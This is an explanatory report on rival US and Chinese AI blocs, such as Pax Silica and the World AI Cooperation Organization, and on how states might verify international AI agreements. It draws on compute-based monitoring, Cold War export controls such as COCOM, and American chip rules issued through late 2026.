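# Rival blocs and failed verification in international AI governance

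## What do AI blocs and verification failure mean?

Frontier AI usually means the most capable current general-purpose AI systems. The United States and China lead in building them, and each government has begun to gather other states around its own technology. The two governments compete but also discuss managing the dangers together. It is an open question whether their groups could turn hostile and end up with no way to check what the other is building.

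If two rival governments both thought some kind of AI system was too dangerous to build, each might be willing to hold back, provided the other did too. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, point out that one-sided restraint could put a state at a strategic disadvantage and would do very little against some risks. For example, a country that keeps its own systems away from terrorists is still exposed to what terrorists can do with a careless rival's systems. So if neither side can check the other, both may keep building even where both would rather stop. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, compare this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by cheating whatever the other does, but both finish worse off than if they had cooperated. Harack (2026) argues in *AI Verification*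 that preventing a war might require credible evidence that a rival is not militarizing its civilian AI resources.

Blocs and failed checking are separate problems, though, and either can turn up without the other.

### What counts as a bloc

A bloc is a group of states that both share access to a technology among themselves and deny it to a rival group. Countries that pool their chip industries but sell to anyone who can pay are not a bloc, and neither is a single government with an export ban.

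According to ABC News' *As the US and China form AI blocs, countries are increasingly torn* (2026), the two current candidates for rival AI blocs are Pax Silica, an American-led group for AI supply chains, and the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China started. The US State Department says that a country cannot be a trusted partner in Pax Silica while taking a substantive part in competing initiatives. Kazakhstan has joined both groups anyway, which makes it a hedging state, meaning one that keeps ties to both sides to avoid depending on either.

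An AI bloc differs from both a military alliance and a trade club. Members of a military alliance promise to defend each other, as NATO's members did by treaty. Pax Silica is a non-binding political declaration, as The Standard's *Handshakes and the ‘Silicon Curtain’* points out, so a member that moves closer to Beijing breaks no treaty. A trade club makes commerce easier for its members, usually without trying to deny anyone a technology. IANS's *Pax Silica and WAICO may herald new era of bloc politics* (2026) describes both groups as more than trade clubs because they also shape standards and investment, though this probably describes their ambitions better than their actions so far.

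Shared standards are even looser. States can agree on how people ought to build or use AI without giving or refusing each other anything. UNESCO's 193 member states adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI in 2021, according to Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Such a recommendation does not determine who may buy chips.

In practice, AI blocs are not fully separate. García-Herrero (2026), in *The Asymmetric Fracture of Global AI*, argues that governments can isolate hardware supply chains by policy, but that software crosses borders too easily for a complete split. If she is right, decoupling (the separation of two economies' technology supply chains, by policy or by substitution) will go much further in chips than in AI models.

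### Monitoring, verification and enforcement

Monitoring means collecting information about what another state is doing. Verification means using that information to judge whether the state is keeping an agreement. Enforcement comes afterwards and means penalizing or stopping a violator.

Photographing a new data centre by satellite is monitoring. Using the photograph to judge whether the data centre breaks a promised limit is verification, so it depends on an earlier promise. Cutting off a violator's supply of chips is enforcement. Different bodies can do these jobs. In the nuclear field, according to Baker and colleagues, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) verifies compliance and refers apparent violations to states, mainly by reporting to the UN Security Council.

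States get information about each other's compliance in two ways. They can use national technical means, which are their own satellites, sensors and signals intelligence, without the other side's help. Or the other side can cooperate, for example by accepting on-site inspections, in which foreign or international inspectors visit a facility under agreed rules. Harack and colleagues call the state trying to show its compliance the Prover and the state examining the evidence the Verifier. In an agreement between equals, each state would have to be both.

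Outside observation reveals only part of what a state is doing with AI. A satellite can identify a large building with a lot of cooling equipment on the roof, but it cannot show which program the chips inside are running. Harack and colleagues conclude that unilateral methods are of limited use for checking rules about computation, so checking most such rules requires the consent of the state under inspection. That state then faces the transparency-security trade-off, in which access good enough to prove compliance also reveals secrets that a rival could exploit.

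### Five failures

"Verification failure" can mean any of these:

1. The states reach no agreement, because at least one refuses inspection.
2. They reach an agreement that has no inspection in it.
3. Inspectors look, and miss a violation.
4. Inspectors find a violation, and nobody acts on it.
5. A state lets inspectors in and later shuts them out.

Refused inspection leaves the least trace, because the states never sign a treaty that could be violated. They go without a deal that both sides might have preferred to what they got. This makes the historical record a bit misleading, since the treaties that states signed are much easier to list than the ones they gave up on.

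In November 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Shenzhen, without any provision for inspection, that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the agreement as meaning that no major military operation should start without a person involved, according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* in The Straits Times. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how this will work. The promise may still be worth having, because each government has its own reasons not to let a machine start a war and might keep its word without inspection. But the other side would have to take that on trust, and adding inspection later would be difficult because military AI is close to the hardest case to verify. Harack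 and colleagues rate rules on AI-enabled weapons as very hard to verify today and still hard after five years of serious effort, whereas they expect the same effort to make rules on data-centre computing verifiable.

Inspectors can visit every declared site, find everything in order, and still miss forbidden work in a building that nobody declared. AI chips outside the declared facilities are known as hidden capacity. Baker and colleagues therefore split the inspectors' job into checking that declared uses of AI chips are what the state claims, and checking that there are no undeclared ones. A careful cheat would exploit the weaker check, so strengthening only the other one does little good. Inspectors can also find a violation too late. In a breakout, a state moves from compliance to a forbidden capability before others can respond, so discovering it a month later is of little help. A missed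 violation can be worse than having no agreement, because the honest party has held back and thinks itself safe.

When a violation is detected but goes unanswered, enforcement has failed rather than verification. Enforcement would be difficult in any agreement between the United States and China. Nuclear violations can be referred to the UN Security Council, but both countries hold vetoes there, so either could block action against itself. They would need some other response, and the most likely one is that the injured party stops restraining itself too.

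A government might shut inspectors out to hide cheating, or because relations have soured over something else. Baker and colleagues note that in nuclear non-proliferation others can presume that a state which refuses to cooperate is hiding a violation, and that an agreement could make the refusal itself a violation. Either approach settles who is at fault, but the other side still knows only what was in the building at the last visit, and that information becomes outdated.

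### Why agreements target compute

To make an AI model, developers mainly need data, algorithms and compute, which is the processing capacity used to train or run the model. Anyone with access can copy data and algorithms without removing the originals. Compute comes from chips, which are physical objects that can only be in one place at a time, and inspectors can count them, seal them or switch them off. This is mainly why Harack and colleagues think compute is the easiest of the three to control verifiably.

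Most of the relevant compute comes from AI accelerators, which are chips designed for AI calculations, such as Nvidia's H100. A data centre houses thousands of these chips and supplies their power and cooling. In a training run, the chips process a huge body of data and repeatedly adjust the model's internal numbers until the model performs well. The size of a run is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) it uses, each a single piece of arithmetic such as an addition or a multiplication. FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures how fast a chip works.

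A rough sum gives a feel for the scale. An H100 can do about 10^15 FLOP/s at the precision common in training. Take 10,000 of them, assume that they manage 40% of their rated speed, and run them for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds:

10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7,800,000 ≈ 3 × 10^25 FLOP

An agreement might set a compute threshold above which its rules apply. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) note in *How to Catch a GPU* that negotiators could write the threshold in FLOP, which measures total compute, or in FLOP/s, which measures speed. The choice matters because a cheat could reach the same total with fewer chips by training for longer. A limit on total FLOP would cover a 900-day run on only 1,000 H100s, while a limit on FLOP/s might not. However, AI advances a lot in two and a half years, so the model might no longer be a concern by the time it was finished.

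Baker and colleagues' proposals cover only work that uses thousands of high-end chips for several months, and they note that frontier developers were already approaching hundreds of thousands of chips by early 2025. Ten thousand H100s need about 10 megawatts of power, and Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably find data centres above that size but might miss smaller ones. They also cite Epoch AI, a research group that counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch traced 15.7 million of these to the companies that own them, but identified the buildings that house only 15% of the total. It looked only for big sites, mostly through public sources, so an intelligence agency would presumably do better.

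New chips should be easier to track than old ones because their production depends on a few firms, which Koopmanschap and Barten list. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuit patterns. TSMC in Taiwan fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, which do the calculating, and dominates the advanced packaging that joins them to their memory. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make that memory, a fast stacked type called high-bandwidth memory. Inspectors at a handful of sites could therefore count nearly every new accelerator, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect that such tracking would work today.

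All of these firms are based in the United States or in places with close ties to it. A government that can pressure them can deny its rival the best chips, which is how one builds a bloc. So chips are about the easiest part of AI to verify and to withhold, and anyone who wants to use them for verification has to deal with governments that are already withholding them from rivals.

Targeting compute may also become less effective over time, because better algorithms may let developers reach a dangerous capability with fewer chips. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that as the compute required shrinks, the search for hidden capacity becomes hopeless first. Separately, Baker and colleagues concede that it is unclear whether a frontier model has to run at large scale to do harm.

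### Rival blocs that check each other

States may belong to one group or to rival groups, and in either case they may or may not check each other, which gives four combinations.

| | Shared checking | No shared checking |
|---|---|---|
| **One group** | Members of the chemical weapons treaty accept inspections by a common body | At the 2023 AI Safety Summit, 28 nations commissioned a joint science report and set up no inspections |
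| **Rival groups** | The United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other under their 1987 missile treaty | The United States and China in late 2026 exchange warnings about AI incidents, with no announced inspections |

The rows are rough, since China attended the 2023 summit and many rivals belong to the chemical weapons treaty. Those two cases are in the top row because everyone takes part in the same body on the same terms. A common body can also offer something in return for inspection. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) gives two examples: the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons supports its members' peaceful chemistry, and the IAEA supports peaceful nuclear energy.

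The United States and China are in the bottom right corner. In a speech reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two governments to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, and that they had agreed on a direct channel for reporting serious incidents to each other. He did not mention inspection. Within days of the speech, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips again.

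Hostile blocs can share verification, though people tend to assume they can't. In 1987, while NATO and the Warsaw Pact still faced each other across a divided Germany, Washington and Moscow signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which included inspections. Harack and colleagues credit new ways of verifying missiles with making that sort of deal politically possible. The START I treaty of 1991 led to hundreds of on-site inspections in its first few years, according to the notes to a draft AI treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), although the Warsaw Pact had dissolved by then.

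AI would not necessarily go the same way. A missile can be recognized on sight, but the same chips can train a weather model or a prohibited system. Some Chinese and Western researchers think verification is worth attempting. In their joint paper, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that it could widen the range of risks on which the two countries cooperate. They add that the available methods differ in maturity, and that finding arrangements acceptable to both governments will take more research and testing.

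## What draws states into rival technology blocs?

A state that joins a technology bloc has to give up customers and suppliers on the other side. It may join anyway because it fears the rival, or because it mistakes the rival's precautions for threats. It may also be afraid of losing its own allies, or hold something that the rival can't do without. These reasons often overlap, but each leads to different predictions about which states will join, hedge or eventually leave.

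### Balancing against a threat

An old idea in international relations is that states ally against the strongest state. In the 1980s, the American political scientist Stephen Walt argued that they ally against the state that threatens them most. In his balance-of-threat theory, the threat a state poses depends on its overall power, its distance, its ability to attack and what others think it intends. The alternative is to bandwagon, or side with the stronger power, perhaps in the hope of being left alone.

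The amendment helps to explain the Cold War. The United States was richer than the Soviet Union throughout, yet most of Western Europe sided with the Americans, largely because the Soviet army was much closer. On this theory, the keenest members of a bloc are the rival's neighbours that fear it. States that fear neither side much will hedge, and so will states whose main enemy is someone else. Pakistan joined American-led pacts in the 1950s mostly because it feared India, so it was not a very dependable member of a group aimed at Moscow. Members leave when they stop believing the rival is hostile, even if it keeps its weapons.

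A bloc's leader can attract members more easily if states usually balance, or ally against whoever threatens them, because fear of the rival brings in most of the members. If states usually bandwagon, or join the stronger side, the leader has to keep looking likely to win. The theory's weakness is that perceived intentions are hard to measure, so analysts can easily decide after the fact that a state must have felt threatened.

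### The security dilemma

States that want only to keep what they have can still frighten each other into hostility, because the steps a state takes to protect itself often leave others less safe (Jervis, 1978, *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*). Britain, for example, needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same navy could also cut off Germany's trade and colonies.

Jervis quotes a British army memo of 1903 on whether to build a railway towards Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. If only Russia built one, Britain would be much worse off. If both built, they would spend a lot of money and be no safer than before. The memo therefore favoured building, and never mentioned the possibility that neither country would.

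According to Jervis, the severity of the security dilemma depends on whether attacking is easier than defending, and on whether outsiders can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. When attack has the advantage and outsiders can't tell the difference, even peaceful states behave like aggressors. AI chips have many uses, so it is hard to tell whether a state wants them for defence or attack. It is much less clear whether AI favours attack, but governments act on what they believe. Before the First World War, most of them wrongly believed that attack had the advantage. A government that expected a short lead in AI to be decisive would behave similarly.

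Such beliefs help to create blocs because states that hold them expect to have no time to find allies once a war starts. Early in the Franco-Prussian War of 1870, Napoleon III wrongly thought he had plenty of time to bring Austria in on his side. Other governments afterwards looked for semi-permanent allies in peacetime. Jervis argues that this search for allies tends to sort states into two camps and raise the tension between them.

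Vulnerable states have the strongest reason to join early. After the Napoleonic Wars, Jervis notes, Britain could wait to find out who was dangerous because it was an island with stable politics. Austria, which had powerful neighbours, wanted a much tighter system for managing disputes. By the same logic, a country with its own chips and plenty of electricity can put off choosing a bloc, while one that a foreign supplier could cripple within months may have to choose early. Jervis thinks fear holds coalitions together better than the hope of gain does, so members are likely to start leaving once the fear fades.

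Officials who don't understand the dilemma make it worse. In 1949 Dean Acheson, the US Secretary of State, told senators that any country that felt threatened by the NATO treaty should remember that the guilty flee when nobody is chasing them. Anyone who reasons this way takes the other side's alarm as proof of its bad intentions.

### Abandonment and entrapment

Members of a bloc also have to worry about each other. *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics* (Snyder 2011, first published in 1984) describes a tension between states' fear that an ally will fail to help when it matters (abandonment) and their fear that an ally will drag them into a conflict over something they don't care about (entrapment). A state that backs its ally firmly makes desertion less likely but gives the ally more freedom to pick fights. If it holds back, it avoids those fights but risks losing the ally.

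Snyder connects this to the choice between firmness and conciliation towards the adversary. Firmness reassures an ally and might embolden it. Conciliation may calm the adversary, but the ally will wonder whether its partner is about to make a separate deal. Snyder's example is the period from 1904 to 1914, which ended with Germany backing Austria-Hungary against Serbia, partly because Germany feared losing its last dependable ally among the great powers.

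A state that relies on a technology bloc's leader for its defence will often accept export controls that hurt its own firms, because it might lose that protection if it refused. Japan was in this position for most of the Cold War. A state that fears entrapment in the leader's quarrels more than abandonment will hedge, and it may leave if those quarrels start to do it more harm than the protection is worth. Hedging can also make abandonment more likely, because a leader that sees a state looking for a second supplier may take this for disloyalty and become less willing to help.

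### Control of chokepoints

Fear explains why a government might want to cut a rival off from technology, but many governments with that aim lack the means. Farrell and Newman (2019) argue that the means come from the way international networks grow. A messaging system is more useful to a bank when other banks already use it, so the largest system keeps growing and smaller ones gradually disappear. SWIFT, a cooperative near Brussels that carries payment instructions between banks, served about 500 firms in 22 countries in 1977 and some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries by 2016.

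Governments with authority over a network hub like SWIFT can use it for coercion, even though the banks that built SWIFT wanted cheaper transactions. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines weaponized interdependence as a condition in which an actor can exploit its position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage over others. Farrell and Newman distinguish two ways to do so: a government can watch what passes through the hub (the panopticon effect) or shut others out of it (the chokepoint effect).

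A government needs authority over the hub, and laws and agencies that can exercise that authority. With its allies' agreement, the United States could monitor and block bank messages. It could also monitor a great deal of internet traffic, but Farrell and Newman point out that it had no suitable institutions for making American internet companies cut other countries off. Some markets have no hub. Oil, for example, has so many sellers that no single government can cut off the supply.

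Where several countries share the hubs, as in advanced chipmaking, their governments have to act together to use them as a chokepoint, and this is probably the most direct way that chokepoints lead to blocs. The leader will therefore work hardest to recruit states with hubs, even if those states don't feel especially threatened. A state without a hub has little to offer and could lose a lot if either bloc shuts it out, so it will want ties to both.

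Farrell and Newman agree that American allies are the most likely to break the network, because they control some of its important nodes or could credibly build alternatives. When the United States left the Iran nuclear agreement in 2018, it threatened penalties against foreign firms, including some that might have no presence in America. European governments began looking for ways to finance trade outside the American financial system. Farrell and Newman expected this to have little practical effect at first, but thought it might start a gradual decoupling.

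### Europe divides after 1947

All of these motives were present in Europe after the Second World War. In June 1947 the United States offered reconstruction aid, later known as the Marshall Plan, to the whole continent, including the Soviet Union. Vyacheslav Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, walked out of talks on the offer in Paris. American officials hoped that recovery would keep poor and hungry countries from turning communist. To Soviet leaders, the aid looked like an attempt to buy the countries that separated them from Germany. Historians still argue about how much American officials wanted the Soviet Union to accept.

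In 1948 sixteen countries formed the Organisation for European Economic Co-operation to manage American aid. The Soviet Union and five East European states founded their own group, the Council for Mutual Economic Assistance (Comecon), in January 1949. Some members had little choice, so "bandwagoning" understates the pressure on them. Czechoslovakia had agreed to attend a conference on the American aid but pulled out after Stalin summoned its leaders to Moscow.

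Other states avoided choosing. Yugoslavia was communist, but after it broke with Stalin in 1948 it accepted American aid, and in 1961 it hosted the first summit of the Non-Aligned Movement. In the 1950s India got the Soviet Union, West Germany and Britain each to help it build a steel plant. India gained a lot from non-alignment because both camps wanted its friendship, and a country that neither side cared about would presumably have gained less.

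Hedging was harder in advanced technology. Switzerland and Sweden remained formally neutral, yet both restricted strategic exports to the East under American pressure. They needed Western technology, and the United States could have withheld it.

### COCOM, 1949 to 1994

Western countries coordinated their denial of technology through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (COCOM), which the United States and its West European allies set up in Paris in late 1949. No treaty bound its members. By the end, COCOM had 17 members: all of NATO except Iceland, plus Japan and Australia.

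COCOM's members kept one list for weapons, another for atomic energy and a third for industrial goods with military uses, such as computers and machine tools. They had to agree unanimously to put an item on a list. A member that wanted to sell a listed item to a particular buyer in the East needed the consent of all the others. Each government enforced the lists under its own laws, with its own customs officers, and COCOM could not punish anyone.

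Most of the arguments were about industrial goods. Western Europe had long traded with Eastern Europe, whereas the United States had little such trade to lose. In 1951 Congress threatened to stop aid to countries that sold strategic goods to the Soviet bloc, but the allies still won a much shorter list of restricted goods in 1954. In 1957 Britain abandoned the stricter rules for China. In 1982 President Reagan went outside COCOM and tried to stop European firms from using American technology on a Soviet gas pipeline. The British and French governments ordered their companies to honour the contracts, and Reagan gave up within months. This roughly fits Snyder's account of entrapment, since the allies wanted American protection without having to join every American quarrel.

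The worst known breach of COCOM's export rules involved two firms in member countries. In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Japanese company Toshiba, sold the Soviet Union computer-controlled milling machines that could shape large ship propellers very precisely. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms maker, supplied the controllers. The exporters described the equipment as a simpler type that the rules allowed. COCOM had no inspectors to check this, so even close allies relied on each other's paperwork. COCOM learned of the sale only because an employee of a Japanese trading company wrote to it in 1985.

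American officials blamed the machines for making Soviet submarines quieter. The machines may have helped, but the Soviet navy had begun quieting its submarines before the machines arrived, and an American spy ring had told it how easily the US Navy could track them. In 1988 Congress banned imports from Toshiba Machine and from a Kongsberg trading company for three years. Japan raised its penalties for illegal exports and hired more people to review licences.

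COCOM probably made advanced electronics slower and more expensive for the Soviet Union to get, but nobody can cleanly separate its effect from the failings of the Soviet economy. The Soviet Union stayed years behind in computers and microelectronics, and its intelligence services ran a large programme to steal Western technology, which they would hardly have needed if everything had been on open sale. But central planning gave factories few reasons to innovate, and the Soviet Union also lagged in plenty of consumer goods that COCOM never restricted. Soviet planners also chose to copy IBM's System/360, and a country that copies will be behind by however long the copying takes. IBM announced the System/360 in 1964, and the first Soviet copies went into production in the early 1970s.

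The members dissolved COCOM in March 1994. Russia still had thousands of nuclear warheads, but Western governments had changed their minds about its intentions, which fits balance-of-threat theory well.

### How denial leads to substitutes

A country that loses access to a technology has a reason to make its own. Before the First World War, Britain had a near monopoly on international communications, and Germany responded by trying to develop wireless. Farrell and Newman describe a similar reaction in China in 2018, when the United States cut the telecoms firm ZTE off from its American suppliers. The Chinese government began to rethink its reliance on all foreign chip makers, although the ban applied to only one company.

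The threat of being cut off from foreign technology may be enough to push a state toward a rival bloc. Suppose that losing access to foreign chips would cost a country $100 billion, and that a domestic substitute would cost $20 billion more than continuing to import. If the government sees a 10% chance of a cutoff, the expected loss is $10 billion and the substitute isn't worth building. If a threat raises that chance to 30%, the expected loss is $30 billion and the substitute is worth building. Western talk of excluding Russia from SWIFT after the 2014 Ukraine crisis had this sort of effect. Putin said that more countries were setting up alternative payment systems, and Russia was reportedly interested in one based on blockchain.

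Once a government decides to build a substitute for a technology it has been denied, the denial helps its domestic producers. They no longer face the best foreign competitors, so they can sell inferior products at home and use the revenue to improve them, while the foreign suppliers lose those sales. If the substitute becomes good enough to export, hedging states gain a second source, and the original chokepoint becomes less useful against them too. The government that controlled the hub also loses information, because it can't watch transactions that no longer pass through it.

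Replacing a chokepoint is slow and may fail. The Soviet Union had decades to catch up in computing and never did. Farrell and Newman expect established networks to resist change in the short to medium term, because a challenger has to persuade many users to move at once. But they think states stay in a network only while the benefits exceed the drawbacks, and every use of a chokepoint adds to the drawbacks. A government that holds one can use it now and speed up the search for substitutes, or save it for a crisis and risk finding that it no longer works.

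### Signs of a hardening bloc

Four signs help to tell a hardening bloc from a group of states that merely issue statements together:

1. Membership becomes exclusive. States can't belong to both groups, or lose something in one by joining the other. If many states belong to both and nothing happens to them, the groups are still loose.
2. Members adopt common controls. When one government refuses to sell something to the rival, the others refuse as well. Published lists can mislead here, since a long list with frequent exceptions may restrict less than a short one that everyone enforces.
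3. Supply chains separate. Firms stop using parts and technical standards from the other side, even where the law still allows them. This usually takes years because somebody has to build new factories, and for the same reason it is hard to reverse.
4. Governments penalize dealings with the other side. They may punish their own firms, as Japan did after the Toshiba Machine sale, or go further and punish firms in allied and neutral countries. Penalties of this kind are strong evidence because they cost the punishing government trade and goodwill, which few governments would give up for a bloc that existed only on paper.

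## How far have AI blocs formed by late 2026?

Washington and Beijing each lead an AI organization with dozens of members, and few countries belong to both. The two groups resemble blocs, but the American and Chinese governments, not the organizations, decide who can buy chips or minerals. Washington's latest restrictions affect some of its own partners.

### Pax Silica

The United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025 with Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia, Israel and the United Kingdom. It aims to secure the supply chains behind AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026). At a summit in Washington in June 2026, Jacob Helberg, the State Department official who designed it, announced nine new parties, including Germany, the Netherlands and the European Commission, according to Jewish Insider's *State Department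 champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026). Counts of the parties vary slightly. Helberg gave 22, IANS's *PaxSilica AI Alliance Grows to 24 Nations* (2026) reported 24 a day later, and ITIF counted 25 by August.

Thirty-five countries also signed a separate statement on AI, which MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) summarizes as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation. Signing it is very weak evidence that a country would join a bloc, because a government can favour light regulation and still buy from China.

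Helberg told Jewish Insider that Israel and Qatar had never before signed the same document. A group that includes both has broad appeal, but its members probably agree on little beyond supply chains. Its most visible project is a planned 4,000-acre industrial zone in the Philippines. In May 2026 the head of the Philippine agency in charge said that Washington had wanted the zone to operate under American law and that his government had refused. Helberg replied that the United States only wanted legal certainty for investors.

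On 15 November 2026 ten participants signed a further document, the San Francisco Declaration. They were the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. Much of the text, which Tulsa Today printed in full, consists of shared definitions. Sensitive technologies are, roughly, those essential to AI supply chains that would give a hostile actor a military advantage or economic leverage, and critical infrastructure includes ports, power supplies and data networks. The signatories call the protection of both "a shared endeavor" and resolve to set up five working groups, on AI policy, the use of AI in key sectors, supply-chain cooperation, secure supply hubs, and security and resilience.

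The ten signatories only reaffirm the importance of cooperating to enforce their "respective policies", so each government keeps its own, and none promises to refuse anyone anything. VOA (2026) reported that they would work together to stop the theft and smuggling of AI technologies, which is a generous reading. The declaration contains no list of restricted goods, no deadline and no penalty, and it gives no signatory a right to buy American chips. COCOM had no treaty either, but its members kept common lists. The signatories also did not agree on a name for the technology. The declaration uses "super intelligence" (SI), the Trump administration's official term for AI, with a footnote explaining that for some participants this means artificial intelligence.

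The ten governments that signed in San Francisco do not include the Netherlands, home of ASML, or Taiwan, home of TSMC. The Netherlands joined Pax Silica in June, while Taiwan has only taken part as an observer. Their absence may mean little, because the signing took place at a "Founders Retreat", but common controls on advanced chips would be hard to run without them.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

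China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, and 29 states signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Unlike Pax Silica, WAICO is based on a treaty, and it will have a budget, a secretariat and a headquarters in Shanghai. Magliveras (2026) examines the agreement article by article.

WAICO is allowed to deal only with civilian AI. Its functions include matching suppliers with buyers among its members, helping poorer members build AI capacity, encouraging open-source development, and aligning national strategies, governance rules and technical standards. None of the functions that Magliveras lists would let it restrict exports or carry out inspections. Its work on standards could still help a bloc form, because a country that builds its systems to Chinese standards will find it expensive to switch later.

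WAICO's member states will make decisions in a Council. Two-thirds of them make a quorum, and if they can't reach consensus, two-thirds of those voting can decide. With 29 members, a meeting needs 20, and if all 20 vote, 14 can carry a decision. The treaty takes effect after only three ratifications. Magliveras worries that if the other signatories were slow to ratify, WAICO would begin as something close to a bilateral arrangement.

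Any state can apply to join WAICO, and a member can leave on a year's notice. Members pay contributions on a scale borrowed from the Universal Postal Union, and with the Council's approval WAICO can take money from companies and individuals. Magliveras thinks WAICO could eventually produce binding principles on AI, and that UN bodies would then find the organization hard to ignore. For now, WAICO meets only half the definition of a bloc, because it offers members access to technology but has no means of denying that technology to anyone else.

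### Who belongs to both

China's foreign ministry at first named only a few of WAICO's founders, as El Financiero's *La ‘guerra fría’ de la IA* (2026) noted. Supercar Blondie, a website best known for expensive cars, published a full list in *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries signing up*. Reuters' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body* counted ten African and 12 Asian founders and named six others. The full list matches those counts and names, and adds only Nicaragua.

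Eight more states signed on 30 and 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026): Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam. That brought the total to at least 37. On the fullest count, which includes the Netherlands, Pax Silica had 26 states and the European Union. Only Kazakhstan is on both lists.

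Qatar may be a second. The Astana Times' *Why Kazakhstan’s WAICO Membership Matters for Its AI Ambitions* (2026) named Qatar and Egypt among the founders of WAICO. This was probably a mistake, because adding the two would give 13 Asian and 11 African founders, which doesn't match Reuters' figures.

Only one of the 62 states in Pax Silica or WAICO belongs to both, but this is weak evidence that countries are choosing sides, because the two organizations appeal to different countries. Pax Silica mostly recruits states with chip industries, capital or minerals, while many of WAICO's members are poorer states that want help to use AI at all. Many of these poorer states may never have been invited to join Pax Silica. About 110 of the UN's 193 member states are outside both groups, even if the EU's signature covers all of its members.

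Kazakhstan is a better test of whether membership is exclusive. It signed the Pax Silica declaration in late June and the WAICO agreement three weeks later. According to The Astana Times, it has since offered to host WAICO's first meeting and a regional office. That is hard to reconcile with the State Department's position that a trusted partner can't take a substantive part in a competing initiative, yet Kazakhstan is still listed as a Pax Silica signatory. Either Washington doesn't regard WAICO membership as substantive, or it has decided not to apply the policy.

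Kazakhstan's AI minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, said that countries now compete for computing power, data, talent and a chance to shape international rules. The government plans a data-centre complex of up to one gigawatt, enough for roughly a million H100s. Nobody knows yet who would supply that many chips, so Kazakhstan has reason to stay on good terms with both possible suppliers.

### American chip controls

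The United States came closest to drawing a formal map of AI blocs in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. Its AI Diffusion Rule sorted the world into three groups, which Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025) describes:

- Eighteen allies could buy unlimited numbers of advanced AI chips.
- Officials would presumptively refuse exports to 23 arms-embargoed countries, including China, and to Macau.
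- Everyone else faced a default cap for each country of 790 million units of total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's speed by the length in bits of the numbers it handles.

That cap comes to about 50,000 H100s. A country could get up to twice as many if its government gave the US satisfactory security commitments. The capped group included India, Israel, Poland and the United Arab Emirates, according to Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025). Three of these four have since signed the San Francisco Declaration, so the American view of which countries are close partners changed a lot in under two years.

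The Trump administration announced before the compliance date of 15 May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. It later licensed Nvidia to sell China limited numbers of the H200, an older and weaker chip than those of the current Blackwell generation. The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026) explains that Chinese firms that couldn't buy Blackwell chips could still rent time on them in Southeast Asian data centres, because export controls applied to shipments. One much-discussed case was Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that runs data centres in Malaysia and bought over $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips in two years. Megaspeed denies diverting chips to China.

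On 16 November 2026, the day after the San Francisco signing, the US Commerce Department issued a rule against such rentals. According to Reuters' *US to curb China's access to AI chips*, the department said it wanted to stop companies from getting round existing restrictions by using data centres in other countries. The rule also formally repealed the Diffusion Rule.

Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre, or a group of linked data centres, anywhere in the world if they know that it will provide more than 12 million TPP to a company from China or another arms-embargoed country. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts this at about 750 H100s. That limit is low for training a frontier model, since a run that takes 90 days on 10,000 H100s would take more than three years on 750. A Chinese company could perhaps still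 rent smaller amounts at unlinked sites, which would be of little use for a big training run but might be adequate for serving customers.

The rule also covers chips that a foreign data centre already owns. A centre that later starts to provide restricted access needs American permission, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. Suppliers must check who ultimately owns the customers, and if a data centre won't provide the information, officials will presume that the supplier knew of a forbidden use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). This is a kind of monitoring, but it relies on company records and China has not agreed to it.

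### The states in between

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, which Commerce considers to have "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil co-founded WAICO. Singapore co-founded Pax Silica and had signed the San Francisco Declaration one day earlier. Thailand belongs to neither, although its prime minister travelled to Shanghai in July for the AI conference.

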